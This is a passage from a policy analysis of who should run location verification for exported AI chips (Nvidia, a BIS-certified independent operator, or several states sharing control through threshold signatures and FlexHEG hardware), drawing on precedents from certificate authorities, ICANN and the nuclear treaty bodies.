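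The group also expects it to be less intrusive for companies to hold the data. They would receive the location data and tell the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, so no agency would have a live feed. The group notes that the power use of each GPU, which operators already track, could reveal when a company is training a model. A location check would show only that a chip was within about 50 miles of where it should be. That figure is optimistic as a guarantee, because it would require a signal travelling at the speed of light in fibre to make the round trip within 0.8 milliseconds.

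Companies might even come to want the checks. The group argues that the United States could approve more exports if it could see where the chips went. An interview in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, worried that new American rules would slow business with honest customers, but said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its orders approved.

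### How much the government would receive

Companies would collect the data first, but the claim that it stays with them leaves out what the government could obtain under the bill. Both the May 2025 version and the June 2026 amendment would let Commerce keep its own record of exported chips and demand the data to fill it. Commerce could leave the data with Nvidia and request it only when it had a suspicion, or request all of it every month.

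The threshold for reporting is also lower than CAIS Action Fund sometimes suggests. The group refers in one place to credible evidence and in another to notifying the government only after confirming a diversion. Under the June amendment, an unexplained failed check could be enough. Waiting for confirmation would protect honest owners from suspicion, but it would give a shell company more time to disappear. Some reporting without proof is probably necessary, so BIS will receive data about many people who have done nothing wrong.

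If Congress wants the arrangement the group describes, it should limit the government's record to chips that have failed a check. Otherwise company control depends on departmental policy, which the next Secretary could change.

### The seller's conflict of interest

CAIS Action Fund's view of the industry's motives weakens its own case. It points out that companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever the chip ends up, and quotes David Sacks, as White House AI czar, saying that they "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Elsewhere it writes that Nvidia "will say anything to keep selling chips". A group that believes this should be reluctant to let Nvidia decide when the evidence against an Nvidia customer is credible.

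A company in this position could weaken the checks without falsifying anything. It could set a generous time limit for replies, accept a customer's first explanation, or take three months over an investigation that needed one week. Each decision would look reasonable on its own. According to Transformer, Nvidia also worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its chips. That gives it a reason to keep checks light even when no particular sale is at stake.

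Nvidia's public statements have been a poor guide to whether its AI chips are being smuggled. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia may not have looked very hard for diversion, so the change does not show that it had been hiding data.

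In written testimony to the same hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) offers a careful defence, saying he believes the company never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China, or would do so. What a seller believes depends on what it has tried to find out. US export rules reduce the advantage of not asking, because they treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but prosecutors still have to prove the avoidance.

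Megaspeed, the Singapore customer under investigation, shows how close a chip maker's ties to a customer can be. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang testified that he never gave that executive confidential information and did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department halted an inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia became involved. That account is third-hand, but if it is right, Nvidia's influence reached the regulator too, and moving the checks to BIS would not have removed it.

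Some pressures work in the other direction. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, available from the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the company's own warning to investors that violations could bring fines and criminal sanctions. Nvidia is also creating a chief compliance officer post, which will report to the board as well as to Huang, and the board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Banks use similar arrangements to police their own customers, but they also have outside examiners who can inspect their files. A chip regime would need such examiners too.

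An examiner would need to see more than Nvidia's conclusions. The chip's signed reply to a location check proves that the chip answered, but the landmark server measures how long the answer took. If Nvidia ran all the landmarks, the examiner would have only Nvidia's record of the times. Repeating a sample of the checks from servers Nvidia does not control would test that record cheaply.

### What Nvidia told Representative Foster

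The conflict of interest also affects what Congress can learn about the technology. MIT Technology Review published Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private position on 12 November 2026. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, is better placed than most legislators to judge a technical answer. He told Reuters in 2025 that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

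Foster says Nvidia's representatives responded to the idea of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". But their trade association publicly called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Foster did not ask the representatives why Nvidia was not adopting the tools voluntarily.

Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account. The magazine had asked Nvidia in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. Bot Mutiny reports that Nvidia did not answer directly and instead sent a statement calling the known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has.

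Only Foster attests to the private remarks, but other evidence supports their substance. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having already described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop". The trade association's position does not quite contradict this, because industry groups had asked for validation "at a global deployment scale", which is harder than getting one chip to answer a ping. Eighteen days after the article appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require its foreign neocloud customers to use a location tool, which makes it hard to argue that the company cannot verify location. How well the tool works against an owner who is trying to defeat it remains uncertain, and Nvidia has the best data on this.

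Foster plans to go further next year, according to Newsroom America, with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. If Nvidia issued those licences, it would decide whether its own customers' chips could run.

### One company with identity, firmware and location

Leaving location verification with Nvidia would give it control over chips' location records as well as their identity and firmware. Separate holders can catch one another's mistakes. Suppose a corrupt employee certifies a false chip, which responds to location checks from Malaysia while the real one works in China. If an outside registry had recorded each chip's public key at sale, it would show that the false chip's key was new. If the employee instead altered the recorded response times, an outside landmark operator's measurements would differ. If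 Nvidia held all three functions, the same employee, or a thief with stolen company keys, might be able to change every record that could expose the fraud.

Fleet Intelligence cannot act on a chip, but Nvidia can, through the firmware it signs. At present an owner can decline an update. A rule that required chips to pass attestation would weaken that choice, because Nvidia could revoke the old firmware, and the owner would then have to install the new version or fail the check. The rule would give Nvidia more control over its customers' machines without explicitly granting it.

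### What governments could demand from Nvidia

A foreign customer who distrusts the US government would gain little from having Nvidia as the holder. An American court can order an American company to produce records it controls, even if they are stored abroad. Congress can demand them too. Hendrix reports that Senator Tim Scott told Huang at the December hearing to preserve all documents on the matters under investigation. BIS can attach conditions to the export licences that Nvidia's foreign sales depend on. Huang told the senators that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully", and promised to share information on smuggling.

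Governments of other countries where Nvidia has staff or customers could also demand data, and some might want the locations of a rival's data centres. Nvidia would then have to choose between obeying that country's law and keeping its promises to the customer. Storing less data would make it easier to refuse, because Nvidia cannot hand over readings it has deleted. Fleet Intelligence stores data for 365 days by default, which makes sense for an engineer tracing a fault, but checking a chip's location requires keeping much less.

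## A certified independent operator as the holder

A company that neither sells chips nor enforces export law could run the checks instead. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, recommends that BIS certify an outside operator to run the landmark and reporting servers. The operator would have no chip sales to protect, and BIS would not have to build a global network itself.

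### How CSET compared the methods

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), in which Feldgoise speaks to Tavenner, compares seven ways of locating a chip on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The methods are visits by inspectors, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, by network connections or by timed pings. Only inspectors' visits and timed pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. For instance, an owner could feed a satellite receiver false signals, or film chips in one building and claim they were in another.

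A simulation of more than 10 million scenarios compared visits with pings, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Visits did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Scale probably explains much of this, because a landmark network costs nearly the same for a million chips as for 100,000, while every new data centre needs another visit.

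Such a lopsided result is hard to dismiss, but it depends on the ranges the authors chose for unknown quantities, such as the number of chips smuggled. It also counts only detections, while an inspector can collect photographs, serial numbers and the name of whoever signed for a delivery, which prosecutors will want. In a companion analysis, CSET favours pings with a small number of inspections, and the main report proposes using those inspections to follow up leads.

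CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", a less optimistic assessment than IAPS's. Any estimate depends largely on what it includes. Besides the servers, a working scheme needs software on the host machines, engineers to maintain it and people to investigate failures.

CSET is also less optimistic about the benefits of location checks than most supporters of the Chip Security Act. It expects the checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

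Even if nobody extracts a chip's identity key, a ping shows only where the chip is. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet would pass every location check. Avellar wants separate checks on who uses a chip and for what purpose.

Feldgoise describes the aim as disrupting large smuggling rings, since no system could stop all smuggling. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, but nobody knows what share of smuggling they represent, so even an imperfect source of leads could help.

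### Responsibility for the chip and control of the servers

A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. If only the current owner had to report on a chip, a smuggler could set up a reseller, take delivery and disappear. CSET would therefore make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, checking that it is there and reporting when it isn't, however often the chip changes hands. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could do this.

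Running the servers is a separate job, and CSET clearly prefers a BIS-certified third party for it. If BIS kept the registry, the operator would report, for example, that a chip with a certain public key answered a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, and BIS would look up where that chip should be. The operator would not need the owner's name, though the chip's network address might reveal it. If Nvidia were responsible for the chips instead, it could still make excuses for a customer but could not alter the measurement.

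CSET recommends that BIS first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, instead of requiring this system from the start. BIS would then either mandate the best approach or stay flexible. This trial period would give Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence a head start. By the time it ended, Nvidia's foreign cloud customers would have a working system and a good reason to object to paying for another. If Congress wants an independent operator, it should set an end date for the trial.

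### How browser makers supervise certificate issuers

Website security already relies on private companies under close supervision. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's site presents a certificate that links its name to a public key. An issuer signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site. Any issuer could sign a false certificate for the bank, which would help a criminal impersonate it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla therefore each keep a list of issuers whose root certificates their software accepts.

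To stay on these lists, issuers must follow rules that they and the browser makers agree on through the CA/Browser Forum, plus each browser maker's own conditions. An outside auditor examines each issuer at least once a year. The issuer must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that someone has stolen its key. It must explain serious mistakes in public, where anyone can question the explanation. Chrome and Safari also reject new certificates that are missing from public logs, so a bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested.

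A browser maker can ruin an issuer by dropping it from its list of trusted issuers. In 2016, Mozilla, Apple and Google stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign, a Chinese issuer. WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated algorithm, and had concealed its purchase of another issuer, StartCom. In January 2017, an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found improper certificates in the public logs from Symantec, then one of the largest issuers. Google took until October 2018 to finish phasing out Symantec's old certificates, because an abrupt ban would have broken many websites.

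The auditors have a weaker record. WoSign had passed its audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, and Mozilla later stopped accepting audits from that office. DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, had also passed its audits before hackers broke into it in 2011. An issuer chooses and pays its own auditor, who sees a sample of its work, while outsiders with access to the logs can look at all the certificates in them.

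A chip regime could copy the audits but not the public logs, which would reveal where the world's AI data centres are. BIS would instead need to run its own tests, for example by putting chips where they do not belong and seeing whether the operator reports them. An operator that overlooked one misplaced chip in ten would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of catching all 50 chips in a test (0.9<sup>50</sup>). Such tests would not expose an employee protecting one particular customer, so BIS should also repeat some of each large customer's checks itself.

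Browser makers can drop a certificate issuer because websites can buy certificates from its competitors. If BIS had certified only one operator, dropping it would stop the checks, and the operator would know that. Certifying two operators, each able to take over the other's work, would cost more but make the threat to drop one believable.

### What BIS would have to certify

To avoid a conflict of interest, no chip maker, cloud company or data centre owner should have a stake in the operator or be a major lender to it. BIS has set similar conditions for "validated end users", buyers it approves in advance to receive controlled goods. They had to disclose ownership stakes and debts, report joint ventures with companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, and stop relying on telecoms suppliers that American regulators consider a security risk. The operator's certification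 should also lapse if its ownership changes, unless BIS has approved the buyer. Otherwise a company with an interest in the results could buy the operator, as WoSign did with StartCom.

A federally funded research and development centre might avoid some of these problems. Such centres work mainly for the government, and federal contracting rules restrict them from competing with private firms. The June amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) already includes people from these centres among the experts who would contribute to Commerce's assessment of chip security mechanisms.

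The security standard should protect the measurements as well as the stored data. Each landmark server could sign its results with a key in tamper-resistant hardware, so that nobody could later change them undetected. The servers could also time one another, as GeoComply, which sells location technology, and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, propose in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology* (2026). This would expose a moved server, but not one that responded correctly to the other servers while reporting false results for a single customer's chips.

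Staff would need background checks, and no employee should be able to change a record alone. Staff should not trade shares in chip or cloud companies, because they would see new data centres come online before investors did.

Liability is harder to settle. Suppose the operator wrongly reports a customer's chips missing, and BIS holds up the customer's next order of 10,000 chips, worth $300 million at $30,000 each. For years, the rules for the most thoroughly checked website certificates required issuers to carry $5 million of professional liability insurance, which would cover little of the customer's loss here. A quick way to correct errors would help owners more than compensation. For example, they could have the right to a second test from different servers before BIS acts. The operator should pay for leaks caused by its own negligence, since it is best placed to prevent them.

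If data centre owners chose and paid the operator, they would favour a lenient one. Paying the operator for each smuggler it caught would encourage false alarms. BIS could avoid both problems by collecting a flat charge on each exported chip and passing the money to the operator whatever the results. Doubling the higher IAPS cost estimate for landmark servers, to allow for staff and audits, gives $25 million a year, or $50 for each of 500,000 chips. The Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS from charging for licence applications, so Congress would probably have to authorise the charge.

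The operator should share data only with BIS and its examiners, keep a log of every request, and have no right to sell the data or use it in other products. Like Nvidia, it would still have to obey court orders for its records.

If the operator went bankrupt, chips would keep running, but checks would lapse for a time, which would help smugglers, and creditors might want to sell the records. After the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a court approved a sale that included its customers' genetic data. BIS should therefore own the records from the start, and a standby operator should hold a copy of the software. If the operator also issued operating licences, its collapse would be far more dangerous because it could halt the chips.

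### Whom the operator would depend on

An operator that Nvidia did not own or pay would still need Nvidia's certificates and revocation service. It would depend even more on BIS, which could end its business by withdrawing certification. Officials who wanted to overlook a favoured company's missing chips could drop the case without asking the operator to falsify anything. A separate operator would at least have its own record of the failed check, which Congress or an inspector general could find later, provided BIS could not order it deleted.

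Certification by BIS might also fail to reassure foreign governments, which is one reason some proposals turn to treaty bodies.

Another objection is that the operator gives hackers one more target. Mark Dalton makes a more general version of this complaint about the Chip Security Act in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2: Building an Attack Surface* (2026). Nvidia would still know its customers and BIS could still keep a registry, so an operator with full records would be a third place to steal them from. The extra risk is easier to justify if the operator stores measurements without owners' names.

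### The vendors' letter to Congress

Companies that might run or supply such a system have a reason to campaign for a law that requires it. NBC's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a group of companies specialising in tracking shipments of sensitive technology had backed the Chip Security Act. Six companies signed a letter supporting it, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, which quotes the NBC report. The companies argued that the Act would make American chip companies more competitive and close loopholes in export controls.

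Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency that summarised the same report, names GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis as signatories. It says the companies predicted higher sales, faster export approvals and larger supply contracts for chips, and acknowledged that they would benefit as developers of the tracking technology. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* invites potential customers to book a demonstration, which confirms the company's commercial interest.

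The chip makers' trade association fears that the Act would reduce their exports. The association has its own reasons to resist regulation, but its members stand to lose if their sales forecast is wrong. The signatories predict higher chip sales, but they could be paid for the checks even if sales fell, so their prediction deserves little weight.

The technical claims made by GeoComply and the American Security Fund also need testing. The two organisations call the chip's identity key "unextractable" and write that nobody can make a chip appear closer to a server than it is, but they overlook laboratory attacks and leased private lines. They would also leave the landmark servers to "trusted entities", without specifying who would choose or supervise those entities.

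BIS need not exclude bidders that lobbied for the law, since the companies that know most about locating chips are likely to want it. But it should write the standard with experts who have nothing to sell, and make the bidders compete on the same test. Each could try to locate the same few hundred chips, some of which BIS had moved across a border and connected through a leased line.

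## Control shared among several parties

An independent operator certified by BIS would not reassure a country that sees the United States as a rival. Some researchers therefore favour a system in which no company or state could change the rules on a chip, or in some versions stop the chip, unless several parties agreed.

Sharing control can protect a key from thieves, who would have to break into several places instead of one. A single agency could get this benefit by dividing the key among five of its own vaults. Sharing can also stop a lawful holder from misusing the key, but only if the other keyholders have different interests and are free to refuse. For example, five BIS officials who report to the same Secretary offer little protection against the Secretary's orders.

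*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains why rival states might want such a system. A state may be unwilling to limit its own AI development unless it can check that others are doing the same, because holding back alone could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it is extremely difficult to find or create a body that every major power would trust to do the checking. They propose building the trusted third party into the hardware.

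### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could inspect it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. Guarantee processors could also exchange signed messages, so thousands of them could jointly attest, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation.

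If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs attestations. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it. This circuit would not be connected to the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The design would be open source, so any government could search it for backdoors, but this would not prove that a factory had followed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes stationing inspectors from each major bloc at the factory, sending processors to randomly chosen testing sites, and examining about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If a saboteur altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent, chance of including at least one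 of them. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls below 10 per cent, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

Some governments may distrust a design that came from another state, even after reviewing it. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Rivals could design the system together from scratch and justify each choice to one another. Or each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs. A backdoor in one processor would be useless on its own, but either bloc could stop the device by making its processor give a different output. The extra hardware might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

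Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. Firmware and software changes would be the fastest to deploy, but they would rely on the limited security of existing chips. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outside developers to modify. They estimate that new chips with the system built in would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed hardware-enforced licences as needing research and development, so 2027 looks too early for anything beyond limited deployments.

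### From the chip's owner to a quorum of states

The same hardware could support very different divisions of power:

| Arrangement | Who decides | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Verification only | The owner chooses which claims to prove | The chip keeps running, but other parties may retaliate |
| Binding commitment | The owner adopts rules that even the owner cannot lift for a set period | The commitment lapses at the end of the period |
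| Operating licence | One or more governments approve particular chips or uses | The chip stops, or falls back to a basic level of use, when the licence runs out |
| Shared ruleset | A quorum of states signs rules that apply to every chip | The old rules stay in force until they expire |

Verification alone gives governments no new way to stop a chip. Aarne and Petrie think it would probably make a more stable treaty than a shared ruleset, because if one state cheated, the others could drop their own limits at once. Under a shared ruleset, the honest states' chips would remain restricted while the state that had found a way around the rules pulled ahead.

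They examine the temptation to cheat with a simple model of two powers. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. Cheating does not pay as long as:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheat's chance of winning < 1

If an uncontrolled race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a government that values winning at 1.5 would need a 74 per cent chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile, and one that values it at 2 would need a 56 per cent chance. The treaty's stability therefore depends heavily on how much each government wants to dominate the other, which outsiders can only guess.

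David Dalrymple, who originated the idea, also wanted the chips to enforce agreed rules automatically and report to nobody, without any authority needing to know who owned them. The first rules would limit what later rules could do. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not achieve this. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, for example, and nobody could justify complete trust in a new kind of tamper protection. Inspectors would have to look for tampering, and they would need a registry of the chips' owners and locations. Somebody would have to keep that registry even if several parties shared control over the rules through FlexHEG.

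### How a threshold signature works

A threshold signature requires at least k of n keyholders to take part. The simplest method gives each keyholder a separate private key. Petrie and Aarne supply sample code for a chip that stores a list of authorised signers and their public keys. The chip ignores signatures from anyone not on the list, as well as repeat signatures from the same signer, and accepts an update once it has counted k valid signatures. The threshold could depend on the type of change, so that replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while adjusting one number within a fixed range might require a smaller majority.

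The other method divides one private key into shares. For example, the key can be the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis. Three points determine the parabola, so if five keyholders each have one point, any three can recover the key, while two learn nothing about it. Modern schemes let the keyholders sign without assembling the key in one place, and the chip needs only one public key to check the signature.

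The choice between separate keys and shares of one key matters most for chips with public keys wired into their circuits. With separate keys, the list of signers is fixed for the life of the chip, even if a government leaves the treaty. If the members hold shares instead, they can issue new ones to a different group, but the old shares still work with one another, so three former members who kept theirs could go on signing.

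Suppose there are five keyholders and any three can sign. Each has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its share to an intruder in a given year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that intruders get at least three shares is:

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.12 per cent

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three keyholders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. A single holder of the whole key would have a 5 per cent chance of losing it, so sharing cuts the risk of a forged signature more than fortyfold.

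Requiring two rival states to sign makes forgery less likely, but makes it more likely that a legitimate signature is blocked. Suppose each state independently has a 5 per cent chance of having its key stolen and a 5 per cent chance of refusing to sign or being unreachable. An intruder needs both keys, so the chance of forgery is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But either state's absence prevents a signature, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 9.75 per cent. If either state could sign alone, the chance of forgery would rise to 9.75 per cent and the chance that neither could provide a signature would fall to 0.25 per cent.

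| Who must sign | Chance of a forged signature in a year | How often a signature fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any four of five | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 23% |

An intruder who steals one share unnoticed can keep it and wait to obtain others. If nobody detects a theft or replaces a share for five years, each share has a 23 per cent chance of having been stolen, and there is about an 8 per cent chance that at least three have been. Issuing new shares every year would keep the five-year risk of an intruder holding three shares that work together near 0.6 per cent, because old shares cannot be combined with new ones.

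### Keyholders that fail together

All these figures assume that keyholders fail independently. Suppose instead that all five keep their shares in the same model of security device, and that there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a flaw that exposes every device at once. The risk of forgery then rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, so adding a sixth or seventh keyholder with the same model would hardly help.

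Shared staff can also let a single break-in defeat control that is split among several parties. In 2022, thieves took about $600 million from Ronin, a cryptocurrency network that required five of nine signatures for a withdrawal. One company, Sky Mavis, ran four of the signing computers and still had an old permission to obtain a fifth signature, so breaking into that company gave the thieves all five.

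Attackers can also trick keyholders into approving a fraud without stealing their keys. In 2025, thieves tampered with the software that staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit used to review transfers. Several people signed what looked like a routine payment, and the exchange lost about $1.5 billion. Five governments sharing control could all make the same mistake if they relied on Nvidia's revocation service to decide which chips were genuine. To reduce that risk, they would need different suppliers, separate staff and their own ways of checking the evidence, all of which cost money.

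If three of the five keyholders are close allies, they can sign any rule without the other two. When k of n keyholders must sign, a state or bloc needs n − k + 1 votes to be sure of blocking a rule, which is three out of five here. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because those states would fear that the others might agree to slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country.

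### The licensing key and the authority behind it

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) argues that whoever holds the licence signing key that a chip trusts is the governing authority. It proposes a way for people affected by an AI agent to decide whether it should run. Each person contributes credits for or against. The system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total value. Five supporters who give 4 credits each score (5 × 2)<sup>2</sup> = 100, while one objector who gives 36 credits scores 36. If support is high enough, the agent gets a signed licence for a limited amount of computation.

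A keyholder could ignore the result and sign anyway, or refuse to sign after the supporters had won. Chandra and colleagues therefore make trust in the keyholder a basic assumption, and suggest giving the key to a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholders' representatives who can sign only if enough of them agree.

Sharing a licensing key among several governments gives them joint control only while the chip checks that key. A chip maker that signs the firmware could remove the check, overruling five governments as easily as one regulator. To prevent this, the governments would also need to share the firmware signing key or have their public key wired into the chip.

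Petrie's 2025 proposal for an embedded off-switch uses the second approach. The paper recommends a quorum to protect the licensing key from theft, and mentions approval by several independent parties as a possible extension. It leaves open who should authorise chips, but suggests domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. It also warns that anyone who destroyed every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. Splitting the key into five shares, any three of which are enough to use it, reduces this danger because the key would still work if a fire or a hostile government destroyed two of them.

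The number of signatures needed would limit how closely keyholders could review each licence. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 security circuits each, and two licences a day for every circuit. Each participating keyholder would have to help produce two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. As with a single regulator, software would have to do the signing, while each government decided which chips to exclude. If the governments agreed on a list and left the signing to a joint office, whoever ran that office's computers would in effect be the sole keyholder.

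### Who breaks a deadlock

The consequences of a disagreement depend on what chips do when their rules expire. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a small group of major states or blocs acts as "approvers", all of whom must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set period, such as three months, and a chip with expired rules locks down. To stop one approver from exploiting the deadline, a smaller number, such as a majority, could extend the existing rules.

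It is hard to choose how many parties must sign an extension. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep operating under them in a hidden data centre. If two of three approvers must sign, any two could threaten to let everybody's chips lapse unless the third gave way. Signing devices that number every signature might prevent secret extensions, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

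The default outcome also affects the bargaining. If chips stop, the state that depends on them least has the advantage. If the old rules continue, a state that likes them has no reason to negotiate. An outside arbitrator could settle disputes, but one who could override the members would be the most powerful holder in the system. A permanent right to run small clusters would make a lapse less damaging, but nobody could force owners to install a fix if that right turned out to have a loophole.

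Aarne and Petrie suggest that an operating licence could need a signature from only one of several major states. An owner's chips would then be disabled only if all of those states refused to sign. This protects owners from political pressure, but a smuggler would need only one friendly government to get a licence.

### Who would verify a treaty

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the US and Chinese governments could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. It leaves collective decision-making aside and describes several kinds of verifier. International inspectors would visit declared data centres, count chips and install cameras. Data centre operators would register their chips with a central regulator, and national intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites. An international regulator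 might also issue operating licences, in which case it might not need to know where the chips were.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart assumed that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They doubted that existing chips could withstand such an opponent and thought secure on-chip checks were at least two years away. Inspections could begin sooner if governments allowed them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists two ways to defeat a data centre inspection: hiding unauthorised hardware and doctoring the logs. A government would probably trust the inspectors' findings more if its own intelligence agency could test them.

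### The internet's root key

Several people already share control of a key on which much of the internet relies. When a computer looks up a website's address, digital signatures can confirm that the answer is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts with one root key. ICANN, a non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Its staff use the key in a ceremony about four times a year. At least three of the site's seven outside volunteers must normally take part, because they control access to the smartcards that activate the device. ICANN publishes the script and streams the ceremony online.

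The ceremony approves working keys for the next few months. A separate organisation, the American company Verisign, uses a working key to sign the directory of names. A chip regime could protect the key for its root certificate in a similar way, since that key is also needed only occasionally. But four ceremonies a year would be too few for signing weekly licences for a million chips.

The volunteers are mainly witnesses. They make it hard for an ICANN employee to use the key secretly, but they do not represent governments or decide what the directory contains. When the pandemic prevented travel in April 2020, some volunteers sent ICANN the keys to their safe deposit boxes, and ICANN used the ceremony to approve nine months of working keys instead of three. Everyone involved wanted the internet to keep running, but rival governments in a dispute over AI might not agree to such changes.

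ICANN's arrangement also depends on a shared supplier. In 2023, ICANN suspended a plan to replace the root key after the maker of its security devices decided to stop producing them.

Two other differences make the system safer than a chip regime would be. The directory is public, so anyone can spot a false entry, while a chip registry would have to stay confidential. Network operators who lost faith in ICANN could also stop checking its signatures or choose another root key, which a chip's owner could not do if the public key were built into the chip's circuits.

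### The nuclear treaty bodies

The test ban organisation in Vienna (CTBTO) shares data instead of keys. It has more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world, which detect the shock waves from explosions or analyse the air for radioactive particles. Stations sign their data digitally, so nobody can alter it unnoticed on its way to Vienna. Every member state can obtain both the raw data and the organisation's analysis, and the treaty leaves the final judgement on a suspicious event to the states.

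Landmark servers could work similarly. Servers in several countries would send their signed timings to every member, so no single government could suppress a failed check. But this depends on the countries that host the equipment. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian radiation monitoring stations stopped sending data. Other countries' stations can still detect a large nuclear test because its shock waves cross borders, but a hidden AI chip produces no such signal. The CTBTO's openness would also be a problem for chips, since each member would learn where its rivals' data centres were.

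Support from the major powers is also uncertain. The United States and China have signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has never entered into force, so the organisation cannot yet carry out on-site inspections.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more experience keeping commercial secrets, because its inspectors work inside nuclear plants. Under its standard agreement, the agency may not share what it learns with other states or companies, though its governing board and staff who need particular information can receive it. A state may ask inspectors to study especially sensitive design documents on the state's own premises, and it may object to individual inspectors.

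In the European Union, and in Brazil and Argentina, the IAEA works alongside regional inspectorates. They share some cameras, seals and measuring instruments to avoid paying for two sets, but each must be able to reach its own conclusions. The IAEA therefore needs a way to confirm that the data is genuine without relying on its partner. Two chip regulators could share landmark servers in the same way, provided each could confirm independently that the data is genuine.

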